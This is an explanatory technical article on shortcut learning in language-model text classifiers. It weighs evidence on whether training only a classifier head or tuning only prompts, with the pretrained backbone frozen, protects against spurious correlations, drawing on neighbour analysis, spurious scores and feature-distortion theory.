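# Freezing the backbone or tuning only prompts against shortcut learning in language classifiers

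## Shortcuts, distribution shift and the ways to adapt a language model

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" to a film review or "toxic" to an online comment. A common way to build one is to take a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned the regularities of a large body of text, and train it further on labelled examples. The resulting classifier can score well on new examples of the same sort while relying on a cue that has little to do with the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One proposed defence is to keep the pretrained weights fixed and train only a small output layer, or a few vectors that the model receives alongside the text.

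Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, illustrate the problem with a toy set of film reviews. One positive training review calls the performances excellent, another calls them strong and exquisite, and a third calls them stunning. The only negative review calls the movie horrible. Each word of praise occurs once, while "performances" occurs in every positive review and never in the negative one, which makes it the most reliable sign of a positive review in these data. A classifier that learns this pattern then labels "lackluster performances" as positive. Real data contain such patterns too. In SST-2, a widely used set of film-review texts, 92% of the training examples that mention Spielberg are labeled positive, although a director's name doesn't express an opinion of the film.

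In the toy set, "performances" is a shortcut (or spurious association), which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, and may stop predicting it elsewhere. The intended feature is the property that the classifier should judge, here the reviewer's opinion. A counterexample is a training example in which the shortcut and the intended feature point to different labels. "Lackluster performances" with a negative label would be one, but the toy set has none, so training on it does not penalise a classifier for relying on the shortcut.

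More test data of the same kind would not expose the error either. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort the pictures by shape, position or the number of white pixels, so new pictures with the same layout could not reveal which rule it had learned. When the researchers changed the layout, a small standard network fell to random guessing because it had learned position. They also concede that deciding which rule is the intended one is a human judgement. Whether a formal tone is a shortcut or fair evidence about a review depends on what the classifier is meant to measure.

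### Kinds of shortcut in text

Single words are the simplest shortcuts and the easiest to plant on purpose. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted "honestly" into none of the one-star Yelp reviews, 25% of the two-star, 50% of the three-star, 75% of the four-star and all of the five-star reviews. They then weakened the association by multiplying these rates by a factor. At a factor of 0.6, 40% of five-star reviews lack the word, which gives the classifier counterexamples to learn from.

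In tasks with two sentences, the word overlap between them is another cue. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, pair the premise "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The actor encouraged the lawyer". Nearly all the words match, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, trace the cue partly to how people make these datasets. Crowd workers who must write an entailed sentence tend to delete words from the premise, so high overlap is associated with entailment. Negation words are similarly associated with contradiction. Yuan and colleagues test whether models rely on negation words by adding remarks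 such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, which do not change the correct answer.

Style can also be a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite reviews in formal or casual English, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and made the style correlate with the rating. For a classifier that had to rate a beer's palate, they also paired comments on the palate with equally favourable or unfavourable comments on the aroma. The aroma cue does not depend on any particular word, so it cannot be found with a list of suspicious words.

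### A change of domain and a broken shortcut

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data in which texts and labels occur together with the same probabilities as in the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data where those probabilities differ, which covers two situations that are easily confused. A change of domain brings new material, as when a classifier trained on film reviews has to sort camera reviews. A shortcut can break even when the material stays the same, because the relation between a cue and the label changes. For example, reviews that discuss performances may be mostly positive in the training data but half negative in the test data. If most of them are negative in the test data, the shortcut has reversed.

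Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put numbers on the two. Let $z$ range over features that do not determine the label $y$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities in the training and test data. The set $S$ collects the features that occur in only one of the two datasets, and $T$ those that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

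The first quantity, diversity shift, measures how much material is new. The second, correlation shift, measures how much the relation between shared features and the label has changed. Its square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. Both quantities range from 0 to 1.

Suppose, for example, that half of all film reviews contain "performances", in both training and test data. In training, 95% of the reviews with the word are positive and 95% of those without it are negative. In the test data, half of each group is positive, so the word carries no information about the label. Each group then contributes ½ × 0.5 × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.225, and the correlation shift is 0.45. If the test data fully reversed the training correlation, the correlation shift would double to 0.9. The diversity shift is zero in both cases, because reviews with and without the word occur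 in both training and test data.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) compiled *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. They distinguish tests on unseen domains from tests on subpopulations that appear in the training data in different proportions. In their toxicity dataset, which is of the second kind, the domains are demographic groups and the main measure is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Their Amazon dataset treats each reviewer as a domain and combines both kinds of shift. They warn that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another.

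Results from Ye and colleagues support this for images. They compared 15 algorithms designed for out-of-distribution data with standard training, which minimises the average error on the training examples, and most of the 15 beat it on no more than one of the two kinds of shift. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for predictors that hold across several training environments, averaged 70.3% on the datasets with mainly diversity shift, against 70.5% for standard training. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested the same method on text with reversed shortcuts, where it beat standard training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points of in-distribution accuracy. This contrast is only suggestive, because one result comes from images and the other from text.

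Which pretrained model appears more robust can also depend on the test. Du and colleagues cite a result in which RoBERTa, a language model trained with a revised version of BERT's procedure, was about 20% more accurate than BERT on HANS, a challenge set that breaks the overlap cue. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026), fine-tuned RoBERTa did better than BERT within its training domain, but its performance fell more on the hardest move to another domain. RoBERTa may still have scored higher than BERT after that move because it started higher, and the two studies used different tasks, but neither test could have replaced the other.

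Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) argued in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that a frozen language model has less room to memorise particular words and spurious correlations. In their robustness experiments, however, they trained on one question-answering or paraphrase dataset and tested on others. The results are evidence about a change of domain, but they don't show what happens when a cue's correlation with the label reverses.

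### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

This literature relies mainly on two accuracies and the difference between them. Biased accuracy is accuracy on test data that share the training set's bias. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test examples that contain the shortcut cue but in which it no longer predicts the label. The robustness gap is robust accuracy minus biased accuracy, so a large negative number means heavy reliance on the cue. The table continues the invented case and counts only reviews that contain "performances".

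| Classifier | Word predicts the label as in training | Word carries no information | Word reversed | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the word | 95% | 50% | 5% | −45 points |
| Reads the opinion, with some errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A developer who had only an ordinary test set would choose the first classifier, which scores five points higher on it than the second. The gap means little without the robust accuracy, because a classifier that has learned nothing also has no gap, as the last row shows. A small gap may also reflect only a difference in difficulty between the two test sets. Chew and colleagues measured a gap of −3.0 points on toxicity data for a model they had trained without the planted bias.

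Real classifiers can come close to the first row. Zhou and colleagues planted the word "honestly" in a dataset of emotion labels and fine-tuned BERT on it. Accuracy was 91.4% while the association between the word and the labels held, and 20.3% after they reversed it. Performance fell less for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, whose macro F1 (a score that weights all classes equally) went from 0.714 to 0.485. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem persists in more recent work. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with two preference-based methods, which learn from judgements of good and bad answers, on mathematics, instruction-following and document-based question answering tasks with planted spurious cues. The preference methods held up relatively well in mathematics,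 while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with long, complex context, so none of the three was the most robust on every task.

### Which numbers change during training

A classifier built on a pretrained language model has two parts. The backbone is the pretrained model without a task-specific output layer. It turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers called the text's representation. The classifier head is a small layer that maps this vector to a label. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write the classifier as $f(x)=v^{\top}g_B(x)$, where $B$ is the weights of the backbone, $v$ is the weights of a linear head and $x$ is the input. Pretraining supplies the starting value of $B$, written $B_0$. The head has no pretrained weights, so it usually starts from random ones.

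Full fine-tuning updates $B$ and $v$ together. Because every layer of the backbone can change, a review's vector may be quite different afterwards, and two reviews whose vectors were far apart may end up close together.

Head-only training keeps $B=B_0$ and updates only $v$. Each text keeps the vector it had before, and training changes only how much each number in that vector counts towards each label. When the head is linear, this method is usually called a linear probe. BERT's base version represents a text by 768 numbers, so a linear head for two labels has 1,538 adjustable values, compared with roughly 110 million in the backbone.

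Prompt tuning also keeps the backbone's weights fixed, but it adds trainable vectors at the input. A language model first converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector. Lester and colleagues put a short series of extra vectors in front of these and train only the extra ones. Unlike the vectors of a written prompt, the added vectors need not correspond to any words. For the largest T5 model, full fine-tuning changes 11 billion numbers, while a prompt of five vectors has 20,480. Their version has no separate head, because T5 writes out the label as text. Chew and colleagues use a later variant that trains continuous prompts together with a classifier head.

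Head-only training and prompt tuning both keep the backbone's weights fixed, but only head-only training also fixes the representation of a text. In prompt tuning, the added vectors interact with the text inside the network, so the representation can shift. Chew and colleagues therefore describe prompt tuning as only a partial restraint on the model's output.

### The defence as four premises

The case for freezing the backbone or tuning only prompts is an argument with four premises, and each can fail separately.

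1. Full fine-tuning changes the representation to fit the shortcut. Chew and colleagues report such a change for words like "movie" and "people", which moved towards terms of blame and abuse after training on biased reviews and comments. If the representation stayed sound and only the head went wrong, freezing the backbone would protect the wrong part.

2. Freezing the backbone or tuning only prompts prevents that change. For head-only training this is true by construction. For prompt tuning it is a claim about how far a few added vectors can push the representation, and only experiments can settle it.

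3. The unchanged representation does not itself lead the classifier to the shortcut. Chew and colleagues assume that a pretrained model is unlikely to carry the bias because it has never seen the task's labels, and they place bias in the pretraining text outside the scope of their method. Yet a vector that has never met a label may still record that a review contains "performances", and a head trained without counterexamples can use that.

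4. The unchanged representation holds enough for the task. A head can only weigh what the backbone supplies. If the frozen vector does not separate praise from blame, the classifier may show a small robustness gap simply because it is poor on both tests.

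## How full fine-tuning changes word representations to fit a shortcut

Premise 1 is that full fine-tuning changes the backbone's representation to fit the shortcut. Chew and colleagues tested this by planting a shortcut word in the training data and checking which words lay closest to it before and after fine-tuning. If the premise is right, a neutral word that happens to appear with one label should end up among words that express that label.

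### Two datasets with a planted shortcut

The sentiment data came from a collection of Amazon reviews, each labeled positive or negative, with 3.6 million for training and 400,000 for testing. To save computing time, the researchers randomly drew 50,000 reviews from each set. For toxicity they used Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and counted a comment as toxic if more than half of its annotators called it toxic. Only 8% of the comments were toxic by this standard, so the researchers discarded enough of the others to balance the classes, then took 50,000 comments for training and 50,000 for testing.

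They planted the shortcuts by leaving examples out, without altering any text. After filtering, the training data satisfied three conditions:

$$p(\text{positive}\mid \text{"book"}\in x)=1$$

$$p(\text{negative}\mid \text{"movie"}\in x)=1$$

$$p(\text{toxic}\mid \text{"people"}\in x)=1$$

The first two apply to the Amazon reviews and the third to the Jigsaw comments. No counterexamples to the three shortcuts remain. For comparison, the researchers drew a random, unbiased set of the same size from the original data, so the amount of data cannot explain a difference between the two trained models.

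They chose "book" and "movie" because both words are frequent and the pretrained RoBERTa-base model places them close together, which makes any later separation easy to see.

### Neighbours before and after training

Chew and colleagues computed a vector for the target word and for each of the 50,265 entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary. They fed each one to the model by itself, between the markers that open and close a text, and averaged the last layer's output vectors. They then ranked the entries by cosine similarity to the target word, $\cos(u,v)=u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The table gives some of the nearest neighbours.

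| Word | Label in the biased data | Neighbours before fine-tuning | Neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie | negative | film, music, online, drug | flawed, disappointing, fooled, wasted |
| book | positive | cook, store, meat, coal, library | perfect, benefited, remarkable, amazingly |
| people | toxic | women, things, money, citizens | stupidity, idiots, hypocrisy, coward |

Two words that started close together moved to opposite ends of the sentiment scale. Chew and colleagues conclude that the words lost their meaning. The neighbour lists are better evidence that the words took on the label's meaning than that they lost their own, because "book" already had odd neighbours, "coal" and "meat", before fine-tuning.

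Training has this effect because the head applies the same weights to every review, so the backbone can reduce the error by shifting positive reviews in the direction that the head scores as positive. In the biased data, a shift triggered by "book" is at least as reliable as one triggered by "perfect", and no training example penalises it. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) tracked a similar process in tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. The centres of three label clusters lay close together in BERT's last layer before training and moved apart during it. The paper treats the wider gaps as an aid to generalisation, which they may well be when the data is sound. The problem in the Amazon experiment is that "book" happened to coincide with positive labels.

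### A score for the change

Chew and colleagues turn the comparison of neighbours into a number, the spurious score of a word:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|f^{*}(\mathcal{N}_i^{\theta_0})-f^{*}(\mathcal{N}_i^{\theta})\right|$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the backbone's pretrained weights and $\theta$ its weights after fine-tuning. $\mathcal{N}_i^{\theta_0}$ and $\mathcal{N}_i^{\theta}$ are the word's $i$-th nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, and $K$ is the number of neighbours, which the researchers set to 100. The reference classifier $f^{*}$ is a RoBERTa model that they fine-tuned on the unbiased data. Given a neighbour, it returns the probability of one of the two labels, say "positive". The vertical bars mean that only the size of a change counts.

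In an invented case with three neighbours, the reference classifier gives the old neighbours probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the new ones 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The changes are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and their mean is 0.70. The published scores go well above 1, so they are evidently percentages, and this word would score 70.

| Word | Planted shortcut? | Score after biased training | Score after unbiased training |
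|---|---|---|---|
| movie | yes | 67.4 | 0.09 |
| people | yes | 28.72 | 2.79 |
| film | no | 0.03 | 0.03 |

"Film" is a good control because it means nearly the same as "movie" and was one of its neighbours before training. If fine-tuning had made cinema-related words negative in general, "film" would have moved too. Its low score links the change to the one word whose correlation with the label the researchers had manipulated. The comparison between columns is also informative because both models started from the same weights and went through the same procedure. This is the best evidence in the paper for premise 1, although it rests on three words.

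The size of the scores is harder to interpret. A reference classifier that gave the old neighbours probabilities near 0.5 could not produce a score much above 50. To reach 67.4, it must have given many words like "music" and "online" probabilities well away from 0.5, presumably on the positive side, since the new neighbours are negative. A word that moved from the same starting point to words of praise would then get a much lower score for an equally large move. "Book" made that move, but the paper gives no score for it. A score near zero shows only that the reference classifier rates the new neighbours like the old ones, not that the neighbours stayed the same.

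### Weaker and naturally occurring correlations

A word that always appears with the same label is an extreme case. Chew and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with bias ratios of 0.8 and 0.9, which leave counterexamples in the training data. "Movie" still moved towards negative words and "book" towards positive ones, and the two were further apart at the higher ratio. The only evidence for these runs is two-dimensional t-SNE plots, without scores. t-SNE draws similar vectors near each other but does not preserve distances faithfully, so the plots show the direction of the effect better than its size.

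Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) found a similar effect in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, where they inserted actors' names into film reviews and trained GPT-2, an early generative language model, to classify them. Even when a name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and one in five of those had the opposite label, the model's accuracy fell by 4 points on reviews where the name was associated with the wrong label. A few counterexamples therefore weaken a shortcut but don't remove it.

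Chew and colleagues also looked for the same movement in unfiltered data. In SST-2, where "Spielberg" has a bias ratio of 0.92, the name's neighbours before fine-tuning were mostly words with similar spelling, such as "Spiegel", "Goldberg" and "iceberg". After fine-tuning, they included "exquisite", "dedicated" and "remarkable". In the Jigsaw sample, "Canada" has a bias ratio of 0.94 towards the toxic label, and its neighbours changed from "Spain", "Australia" and "Italy" to "hypocrisy", "ridiculous" and "stupid". The words "gay" (0.89) and "black" (0.76) ended up near insults and the names of other groups, which suggests how a toxicity filter might learn to penalise comments that merely mention those groups. These cases resemble the planted ones, but there is no model trained on unbiased data to compare them with.

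The score can also be used to detect spurious words, by computing it for every word in the vocabulary and inspecting the top-ranked ones. A developer with a suspect dataset has no unbiased model to use as $f^{*}$, so Chew and colleagues used the model they had fine-tuned on the suspect data. Three annotators judged by majority vote whether each flagged word was causally related to the labels. Precision, the share of flagged words that the annotators confirmed as spurious, was as follows.

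| Dataset and method | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, spurious score | 60% | 50% | 53% |
| Jigsaw, spurious score | 50% | 45% | 43% |
| Amazon, spurious score | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| SST-2, earlier method | 40% | 35% | 32% |

The spurious score has the practical advantage of needing only one dataset, whereas the earlier method, which Tianlu Wang and colleagues published in 2022, needs several for the same task. But about half of the words the score flags are false alarms, and precision doesn't measure how many shortcuts it misses. Some of the confirmed words are doubtful too. Chew and colleagues list "not" and "problem" among the spurious words for SST-2 and "average" among those for Amazon, but "not" can reverse an opinion and "average" can express one. Such cases are hard to settle because the annotators were asked about the word and the task in general.

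The detector can also miss shortcuts because it uses the suspect model as its own reference. Suppose the model has learned to treat the names of many groups as toxic. If the old neighbours of one such name are the names of other groups, the model already rates them as toxic, so a move towards insults barely changes the score. The detector would then work worst on a family of related shortcuts. Chew and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the formula.

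### Isolated words and cosine similarity

The neighbour lists describe words in isolation, while a classifier reads sentences. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, call a lone word an unnatural input because pretraining probably never included one. They tested vectors of lone words, and vectors averaged over many sentences containing the word, against human judgements of word similarity. The averages did substantially better across the pretrained models they tested, including RoBERTa. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) also reports that vectors from lone words "perform dismally" on the standard tests.

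Averaging would not fully solve the problem. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that a single fixed vector explains on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors across contexts, in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. Chew and colleagues defend their choice on grounds of scale. Bommasani and colleagues needed between 100,000 and a million sentences for a vocabulary of 2,005 words, and the neighbour analysis covers 25 times as many words. This is a fair reason to use a simpler method, but it doesn't make the vectors more representative.

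Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few dimensions with very large values dominate cosine similarity in pretrained language models. When they removed three of the 768 dimensions from RoBERTa's last layer, the resulting similarities explained only 30% of the variance in the original ones. The dominant dimensions had less influence on the model's predictions than on the similarities. Standardising all dimensions to the same mean and spread largely corrected the problem. The problem persists in newer models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) traces differences between cosine similarity and rank-based measures to such dimensions across nineteen text encoders.

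This may explain some of the odd neighbours in the lists before fine-tuning, such as "beard", "bomb" and "wood" for "gay". The lists after fine-tuning may be more informative. *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) examined the directions along which the vectors of BERT and RoBERTa vary most. Removing these directions often improves a pretrained model's performance but hurts a fine-tuned one's, so fine-tuning seems to put task information there. Cosine similarity may therefore measure partly different things before and after fine-tuning, and comparing the two could overstate how much a word has changed. That would not easily explain why "movie" scores 67.4 after biased training and 0.09 after unbiased training, since the measure and the starting point are the same in both.

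Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence from words in context in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*. They ran the training sentences through BERT and two related models, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT, and sorted each layer's word vectors into 600 clusters. They called a cluster polarised if at least 95% of its words matched words from sentences with a single label. The pretrained models had no polarised clusters. After fine-tuning on sentiment or hate speech, polarised clusters filled the upper layers, while the lower layers kept more of their original groupings.

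A word's vector in the upper layers also contains information about the rest of its sentence, so words from positive reviews can cluster together even if the model doesn't treat each word as positive. To check, Durrani and colleagues put words from the clusters in front of new sentences. Words from the five most polarised clusters per label flipped 41 to 45% of BERT's sentiment predictions, and up to 91.5% of ALBERT's "non-toxic" predictions in the hate-speech task. One added word shouldn't have that much influence, even if some of the words are negative or abusive.

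They found no polarised clusters in natural language inference, where the label depends on the relation between two sentences. They suggest that a method based on single words may be unable to detect what changes in this task. The support for premise 1 is therefore strongest for single-word shortcuts and does not extend to word overlap.

### Whether the change causes the errors

The evidence so far shows that the representation changes when a classifier learns a shortcut, but this change may cause only some of the wrong predictions, or none of them. Full fine-tuning also trains the head on the same biased data, and the head could put too much weight on the shortcut even if the backbone still represented the intended feature well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) claim that fine-tuned features do remain good enough, but Chew and colleagues dispute this.

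Intervening on the representation is one way to test whether changes to it make a classifier less robust. When Chew and colleagues added a penalty for changing the backbone during training, the score for "movie" fell from 67.4 to 2.28 with a penalty on the output vectors and to 4.83 with a penalty on the weights. Both versions were far more robust than ordinary fine-tuning, as we would expect if changes in the representation caused the problem. However, the version with the higher score was more robust than the other on both Amazon and Jigsaw. A large score seems to be a warning sign, but differences between small scores do not predict which classifier will be more robust.

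Eshuijs and colleagues intervened inside a trained GPT-2 classifier. They arbitrarily chose one "good" and one "bad" actor and put their names in about 0.3% of the training reviews, with the good actor always in positive reviews and the bad actor always in negative ones. A name that conflicted with a review's label then reduced accuracy by about 33 points. The classifier answered by choosing between the letters A and B, so it had no added head.

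To find where the name took effect, they ran the model on reviews with the "bad" actor, replaced selected internal values with those from a run with a neutral name, and looked for the replacements that changed the output most. Early layers retrieved information about the name at its position in the text. A few attention heads in the last layers (components that move information between positions in a text, unrelated to the classifier head) then used that information to push the prediction towards a label. To check this path, they ran reviews with a neutral name and copied in only the values along the path from a run with the "bad" actor. This reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones. Switching off the late attention heads reduced the accuracy loss caused by wrong-way names from 30 points to 6 and hardly affected results on reviews with their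 original names.

This is direct evidence that changes inside a fine-tuned model can cause shortcut errors, though only for one kind of shortcut in one small model. The shortcut lay partly in the information early layers added to the name's representation and partly in how later components used it, so a word's representation moving close to the wrong words is not a full explanation. Because the model had no separate head, the experiment doesn't show how much of the shortcut such a head would have learned by itself.

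### Why a frozen backbone scores zero

With a frozen backbone, $\theta=\theta_0$. Each word keeps its neighbours in the same order, so every term in the spurious score is zero, regardless of the training data or what the head has learned. Chew and colleagues acknowledge this and leave frozen and prompt-tuned models out of their score comparison.

The score of zero means that training has not moved the word vectors, but the classifier may still use the shortcut. If the frozen vectors of reviews with "movie" differ consistently from those of other reviews, a head trained on the biased Amazon data can give that difference a negative weight. The classifier will then be more likely to label a review negative if it contains the word, even though the score is still zero. In fact, the frozen RoBERTa classifier was 12.2 points less accurate on the robust Amazon test than on the biased one.

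The zero is even less informative for prompt tuning, because it holds only if one computes the word vectors without the trained prompts, and the classifier always reads text with them.

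## Training only the classifier head: why untouched features can generalise better

With a frozen backbone, every text keeps the vector that pretraining gave it. Kumar and colleagues use a theory of feature distortion to explain why this can work better on unfamiliar data than full fine-tuning, which starts from the same vectors and has more freedom to improve them. Full fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but largely leaves the features of other inputs alone. The same head has to classify both, so a head that fits the changed features is wrong for the unchanged ones.

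In this theory, the classifier makes errors on inputs whose features fine-tuning did not change. Chew and colleagues found nearly the opposite with "movie" and "book", where the words whose representations shifted misled the classifier. Both count as feature distortion, but a proof about the first case doesn't apply to the second.

### An example with two inputs

The effect appears even in a model with two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a single feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$. The head multiplies the feature by $v$, so the prediction is $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$. The true answer is $y=x_1+x_2$, and the pretrained feature is already correct, with $b_1=b_2=1$. The only training input is $(1,0)$, whose answer is 1.

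Head-only training can change just $v$. It sets $v=1$, which fits the training example and also gives the right answer, 1, for the new input $(0,1)$. One example is enough because pretraining has already fixed how the two inputs relate.

Full fine-tuning can change $b_1$ and $b_2$ as well. Suppose that $v$ starts at 0 and that training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss is $(vb_1-1)^2$, so the three numbers change as follows:

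$$\frac{dv}{dt}=2(1-vb_1)\,b_1,\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}=2(1-vb_1)\,v,\qquad \frac{db_2}{dt}=0$$

The weight $b_2$ stays at 1 because $x_2$ is zero in the training example. The first two equations also imply that $b_1^2-v^2$ stays at its starting value of 1. Training stops when $vb_1=1$, and substituting $b_1=1/v$ gives $v^4+v^2-1=0$. The solution is $v\approx 0.786$ and $b_1\approx 1.272$.

The classifier now fits the training example perfectly, but it predicts 0.786 for $(0,1)$ instead of 1. Fine-tuning split the necessary change between the head and $b_1$, and only the change to the head affects the prediction for the new input. Stopping earlier would not help, because that prediction equals $v$, which rises from 0 to 0.786 during training.

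The outcome depends on where the head starts. All the classifiers in the table fit the training example.

| Training | Starting $v$ | Final $v$ | Prediction for (0,1), true answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 1.817 | 1.817 |

The idea behind training the head first and then the whole model is that if the head already has the right value when the second stage starts, there is nothing to correct.

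Even in the simplest case, the amount of distortion also depends on the size of the pretrained weights. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ both started at 3, a head weight of about one third would be enough to fit the training data. Full fine-tuning from $v=0$ would then hardly change $b_1$, and the prediction for $(0,1)$ would be 0.994.

### The general theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for a linear network, $f(x)=v^{\top}Bx$, trained with squared error. The input $x$ has $d$ numbers, which the backbone $B$ reduces to $k$ features. They suggest thinking of $d$ as 10,000 and $k$ as 100. (The example above shows the mechanism but falls outside the theorem's formal setting, which requires feature weights of length one and more input dimensions.)

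The first assumption is that the pretrained features are good. The true answers are given by $y=v_\star^{\top}B_\star x$, both in the training data and elsewhere, and the pretrained backbone $B_0$ is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the ideal one, $B_\star$. The distance ignores rotations of the features because a head can undo them.

The other assumption is a large shift between the training and test inputs. The training inputs span a space $S$ with only $m$ dimensions, say 5,000, where $m<d-k$. The test inputs also vary in directions outside $S$, which never occur in training. This is close to what Ye and colleagues measure as diversity shift.

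Under these conditions, the out-of-distribution error $L_{\mathrm{ood}}$ of full fine-tuning satisfies the following bound at every moment $t$ of training:

$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}(t)}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^{\perp})}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

The proof drops constant factors, so the formula shows what the error depends on and not its exact size. Its terms are as follows.

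- $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.
- $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^{\perp})$ relates the pretrained features, whose weights span the space $R_0$, to $S^{\perp}$, the directions at right angles to all training inputs. It must be positive, which means that inputs outside the training data can produce every combination of the pretrained features.
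- $\varphi^2=|(v_0^{\top}v_\star)^2-(v_\star^{\top}v_\star)^2|$ measures how badly the starting head $v_0$ matches the ideal head $v_\star$.
- $w_\star=B_\star^{\top}v_\star$ is the correct weighting of the raw inputs.

If the features are perfect, $\epsilon=0$ and the right-hand side is positive whenever the head starts out misaligned, as a head with zero or random starting weights almost always does. Full fine-tuning then makes errors on the new directions throughout training, while head-only training makes none.

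The proof assumes, for contradiction, that full fine-tuning at some point predicts well in every direction. For inputs orthogonal to the training data, the backbone still computes the pretrained features, because gradient descent only changes $B$ in directions spanned by the training inputs. Those features are close to the ideal ones, so predicting well on these inputs requires a head close to $v_\star$.

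The next step uses the general form of the quantity that stayed constant in the example. Throughout training,

$$v_tv_t^{\top}-B_tB_t^{\top}=v_0v_0^{\top}-B_0B_0^{\top}$$

so the head cannot change by itself. Multiplying both sides by $v_\star$ from the left and the right gives

$$(v_t^{\top}v_\star)^2-\lVert B_t^{\top}v_\star\rVert^2=(v_0^{\top}v_\star)^2-\lVert B_0^{\top}v_\star\rVert^2$$

If the head is close to $v_\star$ and the predictions are good everywhere, then $B_t^{\top}v_\star$ is close to $w_\star$. $B_0^{\top}v_\star$ is also close to $w_\star$, because the pretrained features are good. The two norms therefore nearly cancel, which leaves $(v_0^{\top}v_\star)^2\approx(v_\star^{\top}v_\star)^2$. This would require the head to match the ideal one before training began, but a zero or random head does not. Full fine-tuning must therefore predict poorly on either the training directions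 or the new ones.

A second theorem shows that the out-of-distribution error of head-only training divided by that of full fine-tuning goes to zero as $B_0$ approaches $B_\star$. Within the training distribution, full fine-tuning has the lower error. If the pretrained features have some error, no head fits the training data perfectly, while full fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does. In the small example, suppose pretraining had left $b_2$ at 0.5 and $(0,1)$ was also a training input. The best head would be $v=1.2$, with predictions of 1.2 and 0.6, whereas full fine-tuning could fit both answers.

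### How far the theorem reaches

The bound guarantees that full fine-tuning makes errors in some directions outside the training data. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that it does so in every such direction, but have not proved it.

The bound is also weak when the pretrained features are poor. A larger $\epsilon$ lowers it, and once the bracket is negative it gives no information. Poor features can in fact favour either method, because errors from fine-tuning can cancel or add to those from pretraining. If pretraining had left $b_2$ at 1.5 in the original example, head-only training would predict 1.5 for $(0,1)$, while full fine-tuning would predict 1.18, which is closer to the true answer. At $b_2=0.5$, full fine-tuning would do worse, predicting 0.39 where head-only training predicts 0.5.

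The requirement that feature weights have length one fixes the scale of the backbone, which the small example showed to be important. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita (2026) studies scale in diagonal linear networks, where each input number passes through its own chain of weights, and finds four fine-tuning regimes that depend on how the network was initialised. A smaller initial scale in the earlier layers allows a network to both reuse and refine its pretrained features, which helps on tasks that rely on some of those features. This result concerns generalisation on the new task, not under distribution shift, but it is evidence against the idea that full fine-tuning always spoils what was learned in pretraining.

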